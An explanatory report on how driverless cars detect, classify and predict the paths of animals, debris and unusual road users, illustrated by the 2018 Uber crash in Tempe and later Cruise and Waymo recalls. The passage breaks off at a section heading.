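# Collisions of driverless vehicles with animals, debris and atypical road users

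## How a driverless car decides what an object is and where it will go

In a driverless car, an automated driving system made up of sensors, computers and software does all of the driving while it is on. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in such cars in several American cities. Its fleet had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Nearly everything these cars meet is another vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian, but driverless cars have struck dogs, cats, deer, loose objects on the road and people whose appearance or movement did not match the software's assumptions. In the best-known case, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

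A driverless car goes through several steps between detecting an object and braking. A failure at any of them can lead to a collision with an animal, debris or an atypical road user.

### From sensor to brake

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Technical University of Munich, divides driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception, the stage most relevant here, involves finding objects, following each one over time and estimating where it will go.

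In an ordinary encounter, using round figures for illustration, a car is travelling at 25 mph, about 11 metres per second, in the second lane from the kerb. Forty-five metres ahead, a man steps off the kerb onto a marked crosswalk, walking at 1.4 metres per second. At that speed, the car will reach him in about four seconds. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop. That leaves 14 metres, or a little over a second, for everything the car must do before braking.

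Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light takes 0.3 millionths of a second to reach an object 45 metres away and come back, and half the round trip gives the distance. Thousands of pulses produce a cloud of points in the shape of whatever they hit. Cameras depend on light from their surroundings, whereas lidar supplies its own (Waymo, 2026), so lidar works on an unlit road. Cameras record colour and fine detail, and can tell a red light from a green one. Radar uses radio waves, which get through rain and fog that hamper lidar and cameras.

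Sensor range varies considerably. On Uber's 2018 test car, the lidar reached over 100 metres in all directions, and the radars reached 180 metres in a narrow beam or 65 in a wide one, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), Aurora, which builds driverless lorries, claims that its current lidar reaches more than 450 metres.

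Radar and Aurora's lidar can measure speed directly from the change in frequency between the outgoing wave and its echo. But this shift only measures movement towards or away from the sensor. A man walking straight across in front of the car produces almost no shift, so the software has to estimate his speed from how his position changes.

Before it can do that it needs an object to follow. The next step is detection, in which a neural network turns points and pixels into boxes. The network has trained on recordings in which people drew a box around each object of interest and gave it a class, that is, a label such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, a study of camera detectors, describe what happens when it runs. The network proposes something like a thousand candidate boxes per image and computes a score for each class in each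 box. The highest of those scores counts as the confidence of the box:

confidence = max (score for vehicle, score for pedestrian, score for bicycle, …)

The software discards every box with confidence below a set threshold, then removes duplicates. If the man on the crosswalk scores 0.94 as a pedestrian and 0.03 as a bicycle, the software keeps one box for him and labels it "pedestrian".

Tracking links that box to the boxes around the same man in earlier frames and gives them all one identity. A common method extrapolates from his last known position, compares the result with the new detection and corrects the estimate. These estimates form his tracking history, and a longer history gives a more precise speed. Suppose each position is off by up to 2 centimetres, the accuracy that Scale AI lists for the lidar on one research car. Two positions a tenth of a second apart then put his speed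 between 1.0 and 1.8 metres per second. Two positions a full second apart narrow it to between 1.36 and 1.44. A box around a swinging pair of legs is less exact than a single laser return, so real systems need the history more than this calculation suggests.

The software now has to estimate where the person is going. This again depends on the object's class, because people, bicycles and cars move differently. Some systems assign each object an explicit goal, meaning a destination or manoeuvre. Uber's 2018 software, for instance, assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The natural goal for a pedestrian at a crosswalk is the opposite kerb. The software combines the goal with the object's tracking history to predict several possible paths over the next few seconds. Stratil and colleagues report that research now focuses mainly on predictors that learn typical movements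 from recorded traffic, rather than on hand-written models of motion. Learned predictors often leave the goal implicit, but they still take on assumptions from the recorded traffic.

The man on the crosswalk will most likely be 5.6 metres from the kerb in four seconds. Lanes are 3.5 metres wide, so he would be near the middle of the car's lane when the car arrives. If the software had treated him as a stationary object, it would have used the same sensor data to predict that he would stay at the kerb, and it would have found no conflict.

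Planning is the last step before control. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the planner receives the predicted paths of surrounding road users, the map and the car's own position. From these it works out a route, then a manoeuvre (here, yield), then an exact motion plan of positions and speeds. Control converts the motion plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the car slows.

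In this classical design, the planner works from a short summary of the scene. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), the modules usually pass on only a few descriptors of each object, such as position, velocity and acceleration. Early errors therefore carry through to later modules, which have little information with which to correct them. For example, if detection misses an object, the planner treats the space it occupies as empty road.

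Newer designs rely less on fixed classes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and passes on both a list of objects and "embeddings", long strings of numbers that can carry detail for which no class exists. A second network then predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own path. A vision-language model, a slower network trained on pictures and text, runs alongside these and helps with rare scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. It is hard to judge from outside how well that layer protects against an object the main network has missed, since Waymo also says that the network that generates the paths supplies signals for checking them. Some developers, including Wayve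 and NVIDIA, train one system to map sensor data straight to a driving path. Such a system need not use explicit classes, but it still learns from recorded driving, which contains few examples of things that are rare on the road.

### Why the list of classes is fixed

Most detectors in use choose from a list of object classes that their developers fixed before training (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026, *Beyond Known Objects*). The reason is largely practical. These detectors learn from labelled examples, which requires a lot of data labelled in detail (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*). Each new class needs a definition that annotators can apply consistently, enough examples to learn from, and some account of how its members move, so the lists stay short. Waymo labels four classes with boxes in the dataset it shares with researchers: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

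A detector trained on such a list also learns to ignore objects outside it, because everything without a label counts as background. Developers then typically set the confidence threshold at the value that gives the best results on the listed classes, so neither step favours detecting an unlisted object such as a mattress.

How a detector handles the mattress depends partly on what the mattress resembles. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors missed most objects outside their trained classes. They were more likely to find an object that resembled a trained class, but also more likely to mislabel it. One detector trained on street scenes produced no box at all in 59 per cent of the images in one test set. Those images were everyday photographs and the detectors had no lidar, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a car would miss something on a road. The pattern is still useful,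 because it means that the strangest objects tend to be missed rather than mislabelled.

Some software must give everything it detects a class from a fixed list. In the standard lidar labelling task that *DriveOSS* (2026) describes, each point receives one of 19 classes, so a point from an unlisted object gets the closest match. *LOC* (2025) notes that models trained on a fixed list are often overconfident about unfamiliar objects, so a high confidence score is weak evidence that the label is right.

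Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed objects but cause more false alarms about hazards that do not exist or do not require braking. A car that brakes hard for a shadow risks being hit from behind.

The remaining option is for the software to keep an object it cannot identify as unknown. Uber's system had a class called "other" for such objects. Aurora's main perception software handles the known classes, and a second program, the "Remainder Explainer", checks whether the remaining sensor returns come from a solid object. It then computes an avoidance score from the object's size, probable material and motion, so that the lorry steers around a cinder block but does not swerve for a plastic bag. Aurora reports that near El Paso the program detected a charred trailer partly blocking the lane, an object absent from its training data, and that the lorry drove around it. This is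 one success described in the company's own blog post, which gives no rate of misses or false alarms. Waabi's *TriO*, a research model, handles this task without a list of object classes by marking which parts of space are occupied, whether by an excavator, fallen cones or an open car door.

These methods work because lidar and radar signals reflect off an object whether or not the software can identify it. When a car fails to react to an object in plain view, the sensors may well have detected it and the software then discarded it.

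### Four ways of not fitting the list

Engineers call rare events on the road "corner cases", but *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) finds no clear definition of the term in the literature. The phrase "outside the trained categories" is no more precise, because it covers at least four situations, which cause errors at different steps in the car's processing.

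A ladder that has fallen off a van usually fits none of the software's object classes, so it may score low on all of them and be discarded at the detection stage. A more accurate classifier with the same classes will not fix this, and adding a "ladder" class will not help with an exhaust pipe or a roll of carpet. Detecting occupied space does help, because the software can then register a solid object in the lane without classifying it. A ladder's path is easy to predict because it stays put, so the planner only has to choose between braking, steering around it and driving over it. A dog is harder because it can move. Even if the software detects the dog as an unknown object, path prediction will fail if it treats such objects as stationary, as Uber's software did with those classed as "other".

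When a driverless car misjudges a wheelchair user, the cause is usually a shortage of training examples. The *data card nuScenes*, which describes a widely used public driving dataset, lists 503 annotated boxes around wheelchairs and 208,240 around adult pedestrians, or one for every 414. A network trained on so few examples may give a wheelchair user a low confidence score and discard the detection. It may also detect the person but classify them as a pedestrian and predict a walker's path, though a wheelchair can roll quickly down a slope. More examples should reduce both errors, so better training data can help more here than in the other cases. Whether a rare object gets its own class is also partly the dataset designers' choice. The class table in *nuScenes* (2020) maps wheelchairs, pushchairs, animals and debris to "void" for the detection task, so a detector trained only on that task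 has no class for any of them.

A person pushing a bicycle is hard to classify because the pair fits two familiar categories. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines a pedestrian in its labelling guide as an individual travelling on foot and a bicycle as a pedal-driven vehicle with two wheels, and a person walking beside a bicycle satisfies both definitions. The detector can find the pair easily but still switch between the two labels from one frame to the next. A bicycle in a traffic lane suggests movement along the lane, while a pedestrian suggests movement across it, so each change of label can turn the predicted path by 90 degrees. Greater accuracy cannot solve this problem because both labels are correct. Developers can give the combination its own class, or they can base the prediction on how the object has moved, so that the label matters less.

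Software can recognise a person correctly and still misjudge where they will go. Suppose the man from the earlier example is a hundred metres from the nearest crosswalk, and the software predicts that pedestrians there will stop at the kerb. It has the right box, the right class and an accurate speed. If it keeps this prediction until he enters the car's lane, two and a half seconds have passed and the car is 17 metres away. To stop in time, the car must brake at about 3.7 metres per second squared, roughly 2.6 times the braking that would have been enough at the start. At 45 mph, with the same four seconds to begin with, the late stop needs 6.7 metres per second squared, which passengers would feel as an emergency. Crossing away from a crosswalk is not unusual, and it is one of many movements that software can misjudge in this way. PedAnalyze's *Pedestrian Behavior Tags*, the documentation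 of a research tool, also lists people who walk along the lane, zigzag, turn back halfway or drop something and stop.

Better recognition does not help when the car identifies a person correctly but predicts the wrong path. Detection scores would not register this failure because they reward correct boxes and labels, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that such measures may be only weakly related to what the planner needs. The remedy is to improve path prediction by giving more weight to the person's observed movement than to their expected goal, and by considering several possible paths, including the unlikely one that ends in front of the car.

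Real encounters can combine these cases. The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and she was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

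## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: what the investigation found

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue in Tempe. A Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The automated system had been driving for 19 minutes, with Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver, behind the wheel. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Hers was the first death involving an automated test car, according to the public radio report *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (NHPR, 2023).

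The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's recorded data, its video and interviews with Uber's staff. The investigators found that conditions were not especially hard for the sensors, since the road was dry and lit by street lights, and nothing stood between the car and Herzberg. The car logged no sensor or software faults. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, so the failure lay in what the software did next.

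### The last six seconds

The table uses the data that Uber gave the NTSB. It lists when the object's class or predicted path changed, then the car's final actions.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar detects Herzberg and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Lidar registers a new object with no tracking history |
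| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | Class changes; no tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane, beside the car | Class holds, so the software uses history and goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No tracking history after each switch |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary | Class changes; no tracking history |
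| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane, beside the car | Class holds |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Steering plan no longer works; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Action suppression ends; a warning sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
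| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel, which switches the system off |

The car slowed near the end because the software had already planned to slow for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of its predictions put her in the car's lane, so it did not plan to brake or change course for her.

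### How the changing labels led to a wrong path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using that history, so its next prediction could use only the object's current position and whatever the new classification implied.

The software typically assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

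Neither assumption fit a woman walking across the road. The software predicted that Herzberg would stay in the left lane when it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, and that she would stand still when it classified her as an unknown object. It switched between these predictions for about four seconds, and almost all of them implied that the car could continue past her.

The positions in the NTSB report allow a rough check of what her movement alone could have shown. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the kerb of the median when the radar detected her. She had just entered the left of the two lanes for traffic going straight on 1.7 seconds later, after covering about another 3 metres. That gives a speed of about 1.75 metres per second, a brisk walk. The lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at that pace she would take about 2.4 seconds to cross it:

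3.9 seconds − 2.4 seconds = 1.5 seconds before impact

At that point, the lidar found her partly in the car's lane. Software that kept all her positions and projected her path in a straight line could therefore have predicted the conflict about 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was still 74 metres away.

The software's predictions were also wrong while the label stayed the same and the tracking history was kept. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "other", and the software still predicted no movement because that class had no goal. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it stayed at "bicycle". Herzberg walked about 1.75 metres sideways during that second, adding to the tracking history, yet the data show no change in the prediction that she would travel along the left lane. The software seems to have given the assumed goal more weight than the observed movement.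 This is an inference, since the NTSB notes that path prediction relied on more factors than its table lists. If it is right, keeping the history without giving it more weight might not have been enough.

Herzberg was walking from left to right as seen from the car. When the software changed her classification to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking in. Within 0.3 seconds she had moved about another half a metre, and the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

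The reason the label kept changing is less clear. The system may have labeled her a "bicycle" because she was pushing one, but that does not explain the label "vehicle". The NTSB says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

### The claim about crosswalks

*NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, offers a simpler explanation. It reports that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. If so, the car would have failed to recognise anyone crossing elsewhere as a pedestrian, with or without a bicycle.

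The claim probably comes from the *Vehicle Automation Report*, where the NTSB wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The final report contains a similar sentence. Read alone, it supports the magazine's version.

However, both reports also describe the rule itself, which concerned goals. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's observed velocity that they would cross, provided that it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian. That condition would be pointless if the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB also writes, in the analysis section of the final report, that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking (crossing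 outside a crosswalk). The summary in the *Vehicle Automation Report* is also imprecise about the first label, which it gives as "other" although the table beside it has "vehicle".

The press claim is therefore most likely wrong. Away from crosswalks, the software could predict a pedestrian's path only if the pedestrian label stayed steady. When the label kept changing, the software had neither a goal nor a tracking history from which to predict a crossing. Engineers could not have fixed this by removing one rule, as they could have if the software had barred the pedestrian class there. A person without a bicycle might have kept the label long enough for the software to predict the crossing, but the investigation did not test this.

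Uber had good reason to prepare for people crossing there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its training for test drivers covered jaywalkers, and test drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers. The median opposite the crash site had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk about 115 metres further north. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk and had not managed it adequately.

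### Why the car did not brake hard

When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Two limits set by Uber controlled its response. The software could not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, although Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could average 0.92 g on that road. It also could not increase its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, a rate of change that engineers call jerk and passengers feel as a lurch.

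The jerk limit mattered a good deal with so little time left. From a steady speed, the car would need

7 m/s² ÷ 5 m/s³ = 1.4 seconds

to reach the hardest braking that the software allowed. Because the car was already slowing gently for its turn, it would have needed slightly less, but that is still about as long as it had.

The software defined an emergency as any situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding one of these limits. In an emergency, it began "action suppression", holding back braking for one second, or until the test driver took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

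Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of these rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking, so they cannot be used to judge whether the delay was justified. In one of the few cases where the test car struck something, it hit a bent bollard leaning into its lane from a cycle lane.

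After the one-second delay, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

Together, these rules meant that the software could rarely brake hard in an emergency. The delay began only when avoiding a collision already required more than the limits allowed. A second later, the car would be closer and would normally need to brake even harder. The software could then brake hard only if the danger had eased during that second, for example because the person had stepped back.

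When the delay ended, the car was still on course to hit Herzberg, with 0.2 seconds left before impact. The car sounded its warning and planned a gradual slowdown, but a communication delay makes it unclear whether the slowdown began before Vasquez took the wheel. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The design relied on the test driver to handle emergencies but did not alert her when the software recognised one. IEEE Spectrum reports that the car warned its driver while it was suppressing the braking, but in the NTSB timeline the warning came only at the end of that delay, too late for anyone to respond.

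The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be reasonable in software still under development, because such software will make errors. It objected more strongly to combining the delay with not braking when a collision was unavoidable. Concern about false alarms is a weak defence of not braking, because the software had already spent a second checking the hazard by then. Late braking would not have saved every pedestrian, but it would have reduced the risk of death by slowing the impact.

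### The test driver and the missing safeguards

Uber expected its software to make mistakes and relied on the person in the driver's seat to correct them, but Vasquez was not watching the road. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show from 9.16 to 9.59 p.m., throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where a camera inside the car had recorded her putting a phone before she set off. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before impact.

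The NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. They found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the car's forward-facing video. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which can give the impression that she "came out of nowhere", as Vasquez told police, according to NHPR.

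Vasquez was looking away from the road, but accounts differ on what she was looking at. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which test drivers logged unusual events, but it recorded no interaction at the time. According to NHPR, her lawyers later said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone resting on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

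The NTSB saw Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of what it calls automation complacency. People are poor at watching for faults in a system that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse at it as the system improves. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds.

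Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the driver. This let Uber run more cars, but it removed a second person who might have seen Herzberg and whose presence would have reminded the driver to watch the road. The driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

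Uber could have detected the problem from its own recordings. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 test drivers in such reviews who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy made using a phone at the wheel grounds for dismissal. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

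The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. But Uber's system did not fully replace City Safety, which would also brake to reduce the severity of a crash. In Volvo's later simulations, City Safety avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

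The NTSB traced many of these decisions to the division's poor safety culture. The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Company policy was to test drivers for drugs before hiring them and after crashes, but the company never tested Vasquez, even after Herzberg's death.

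Uber had a technical or practical reason for most of these decisions. Simpler note-taking seemed to make the second person unnecessary, and radar interference made it hard to keep City Safety on. The NTSB argued that the risk of removing one safeguard depends on how well the others work. In Tempe, Uber had removed or weakened several at once. The main safeguard left was a single test driver, whom hardly anyone monitored.

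### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of test drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all resulting from the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department.

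Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment. The investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would slow down for her. They concluded only that drug use "possibly" affected her perception and judgement.

The NTSB addressed the software's errors in its findings on risk assessment, not in the probable cause, and faulted Uber for not managing the known limits of its system. It reasoned that software under development will fail, so the safety of a test on public roads depends on the safeguards around it. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement and called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He attributed automation complacency to Uber as well as to Vasquez, because the company had decided, when testing was going well, that it no longer needed a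 second person.

The NTSB lists Vasquez's failure first, but it does not assign legal blame, and the order does not mean that she bore the most responsibility. If people are as bad at monitoring automation as the agency says, a lone test driver was likely to stop paying attention sooner or later, and Vasquez's distraction was partly a result of how Uber had organised its testing.

The NTSB made six recommendations. Two asked the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to require every company testing automated driving systems on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and to evaluate each one. Submitting an assessment was voluntary at the time. Sixteen companies had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

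Two more recommendations concerned Arizona, which required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. IEEE Spectrum reports that a state oversight committee set up by the governor in 2015 met only twice. The NTSB asked the state to require applications that included plans for managing crash risk and inattentive test drivers, and to have experts review them before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. The last recommendation was for Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

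None of these recommendations covers how software should treat an object it cannot classify. The NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of detection, classification and path prediction would be difficult to develop, and proposed judging a company's safeguards as a whole. This approach makes sense for test cars with a person at the wheel, which the investigation covered. It is less helpful for driverless cars carrying passengers, because nobody on board can correct the software's mistakes.

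### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

By then the software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and predicted the object's path from its class and all its earlier positions. It could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. These changes address the errors the software made with Herzberg. The NTSB does not specify whether the software still treated objects classed as "other" as stationary, which could cause the car to misjudge a moving dog.

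Uber also phased out action suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash. It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, so the car could reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. The company said that these changes had not increased false alarms. This evidence is weak because it comes from Uber and from slow driving on one short loop. At 45 mph, the car would have to identify hazards from further away, and unnecessary hard braking would be more dangerous. Uber re-ran the crash with newer software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg and braked in time.

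Uber now kept City Safety on while its own system was driving. It changed the frequency of its radars to prevent interference, and worked with Volvo on which system would have priority when both issued braking commands. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department under an experienced manager and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, though Uber expected its full safety management system to take four to five years to complete.

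### The prosecution of the test driver

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony.

Vasquez never stood trial on that charge. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, NHPR reports. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

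The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023), which amended the sentencing record that September, lists the offence as "undesignated". Under Arizona law, the court could therefore reduce it from a felony to a misdemeanour if Vasquez completed her probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how to divide responsibility between her and Uber.

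## Recalls and inquiries over a bendy bus, a towed pickup, a delivery robot and a woman under a car

Uber's test car had someone in the driver's seat who could have braked. Between 2023 and 2024, robotaxis with nobody at the wheel had four crashes in which the software had also detected the object before the car hit it. The cars belonged to Waymo and to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors.

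| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | San Francisco | The back of an articulated ("bendy") bus | About 10 mph | Minor damage, no injuries |
| 2 October 2023 | San Francisco | A woman whom another car had thrown into its lane | 18.6 mph at impact, then up to 7.7 mph while dragging her | Serious injuries |
| 11 December 2023 | Phoenix | A pickup on tow, which two Waymo cars hit minutes apart | No figure; "low relative speeds" | Minor damage, no injuries |
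| 27 December 2024 | Los Angeles | A sidewalk delivery robot | 4 mph | Damage to both, no injuries |

### The bendy bus

A city bus with two sections connected by a flexible joint pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise car. The car's sensors detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked their view of the front. The bus then slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The car therefore braked too late.

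The software had recognised the bus as one that could bend, and Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that this was part of the problem. The software predicted a path for the front section and predicted that the rear would follow it. Once the front was out of sight, the software gave this prediction more weight than the actual movement of the rear section, which was visibly slowing down. Cruder software that treated the bus as one rigid box might well have braked sooner.

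Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". The case was unusual because the car had to see both sections of the bus first, the rear section then had to hide the front one completely, and the bus had to slow down within a few seconds of that.

Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. It updated its whole fleet two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 driving systems. Cruise claimed that the fault was exceptionally rare, saying that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver and without another collision of this kind. The mileage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the faulty software was in use for only the last ten weeks of that driving. Cruise also said its simulations showed that a repeat was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions.

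The company said the update would greatly improve how its cars behaved near articulated vehicles, but did not explain what it had changed. It may have given more weight to the section the sensors could see, which would also help with a lorry and trailer, or it may have written a special rule for buses, which might not.

### The towed pickup

In Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane on the right, where a Waymo car was approaching from behind. The front left of the car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

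An ordinary trailer swings back into line behind the vehicle pulling it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a towed vehicle that stays out of line because the wheels on its rearmost axle are turned to one side. On a pickup travelling backwards, those are the front wheels, which steer. They roll freely only in the direction they point, so the pickup settles at whatever angle makes them point straight down the road. If they were turned by 20 degrees and the axles were 3.6 metres apart, the trailing axle would run

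3.6 m × sin 20° ≈ 1.2 m

to one side of the other axle for as long as the tow truck drove straight. These figures are only illustrative, but an offset of that size is enough to put one end of a pickup in the next lane.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the software's wrong prediction of the pickup's movement to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, but does not specify what the software predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would straighten out behind the tow truck and leave the lane, as a trailer would, or that it would move off in the direction it was pointing, as if under its own power.

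The second collision shows a risk particular to fleets. Every car with the same software is liable to misjudge a tow truck in the same way, whereas one human driver may judge it correctly after another has not. Waymo described such an encounter as exceptionally rare. That may be true per mile, but the rate per mile does not measure the chance of a crash once a car meets such a vehicle. At least two Waymo cars hit this one, and the filing does not give the number that passed it safely.

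Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall it filed that February covered 444 vehicles, all of which already had the update. As with the bus, the company did not describe how the new software predicts the movement of a towed vehicle.

### The delivery robot

Waymo described its car's collision with a Serve Robotics delivery robot in a federal crash report, which companies must file with NHTSA after certain crashes involving automated driving systems. According to Waymo's *Report 30270-9560* (2025), the car was turning right on a green light while the robot was on the crosswalk of the street the car was entering, crossing against a red signal. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane. As the car continued its turn towards the rightmost lane, the robot started moving again, and the front of the car hit it.

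Waymo's software had identified the robot as an inanimate object, and the car braked hard before the impact, according to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024). The label was accurate, but it didn't indicate whether the robot would move, which mattered for the turn. If the software treated a stationary inanimate object like a box, it would have predicted that the robot would stay where it was. Uber's software assumed this of objects it classed as "other".

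Of the four cases, the delivery robot collision gives the weakest evidence of a software error. Neither account describes the path Waymo's software predicted. The robot may also have restarted too late for any car to stop, and a human driver could have thought it was waiting for the car to pass. Serve had a person supervising the robot remotely, as it usually does when its robots cross a junction, so the robot's movements may have depended partly on someone the car could not see. The accounts also differ on the outcome, since TechCrunch reported no damage to either machine. Waymo's crash report mentions no software change.

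### The woman under the car

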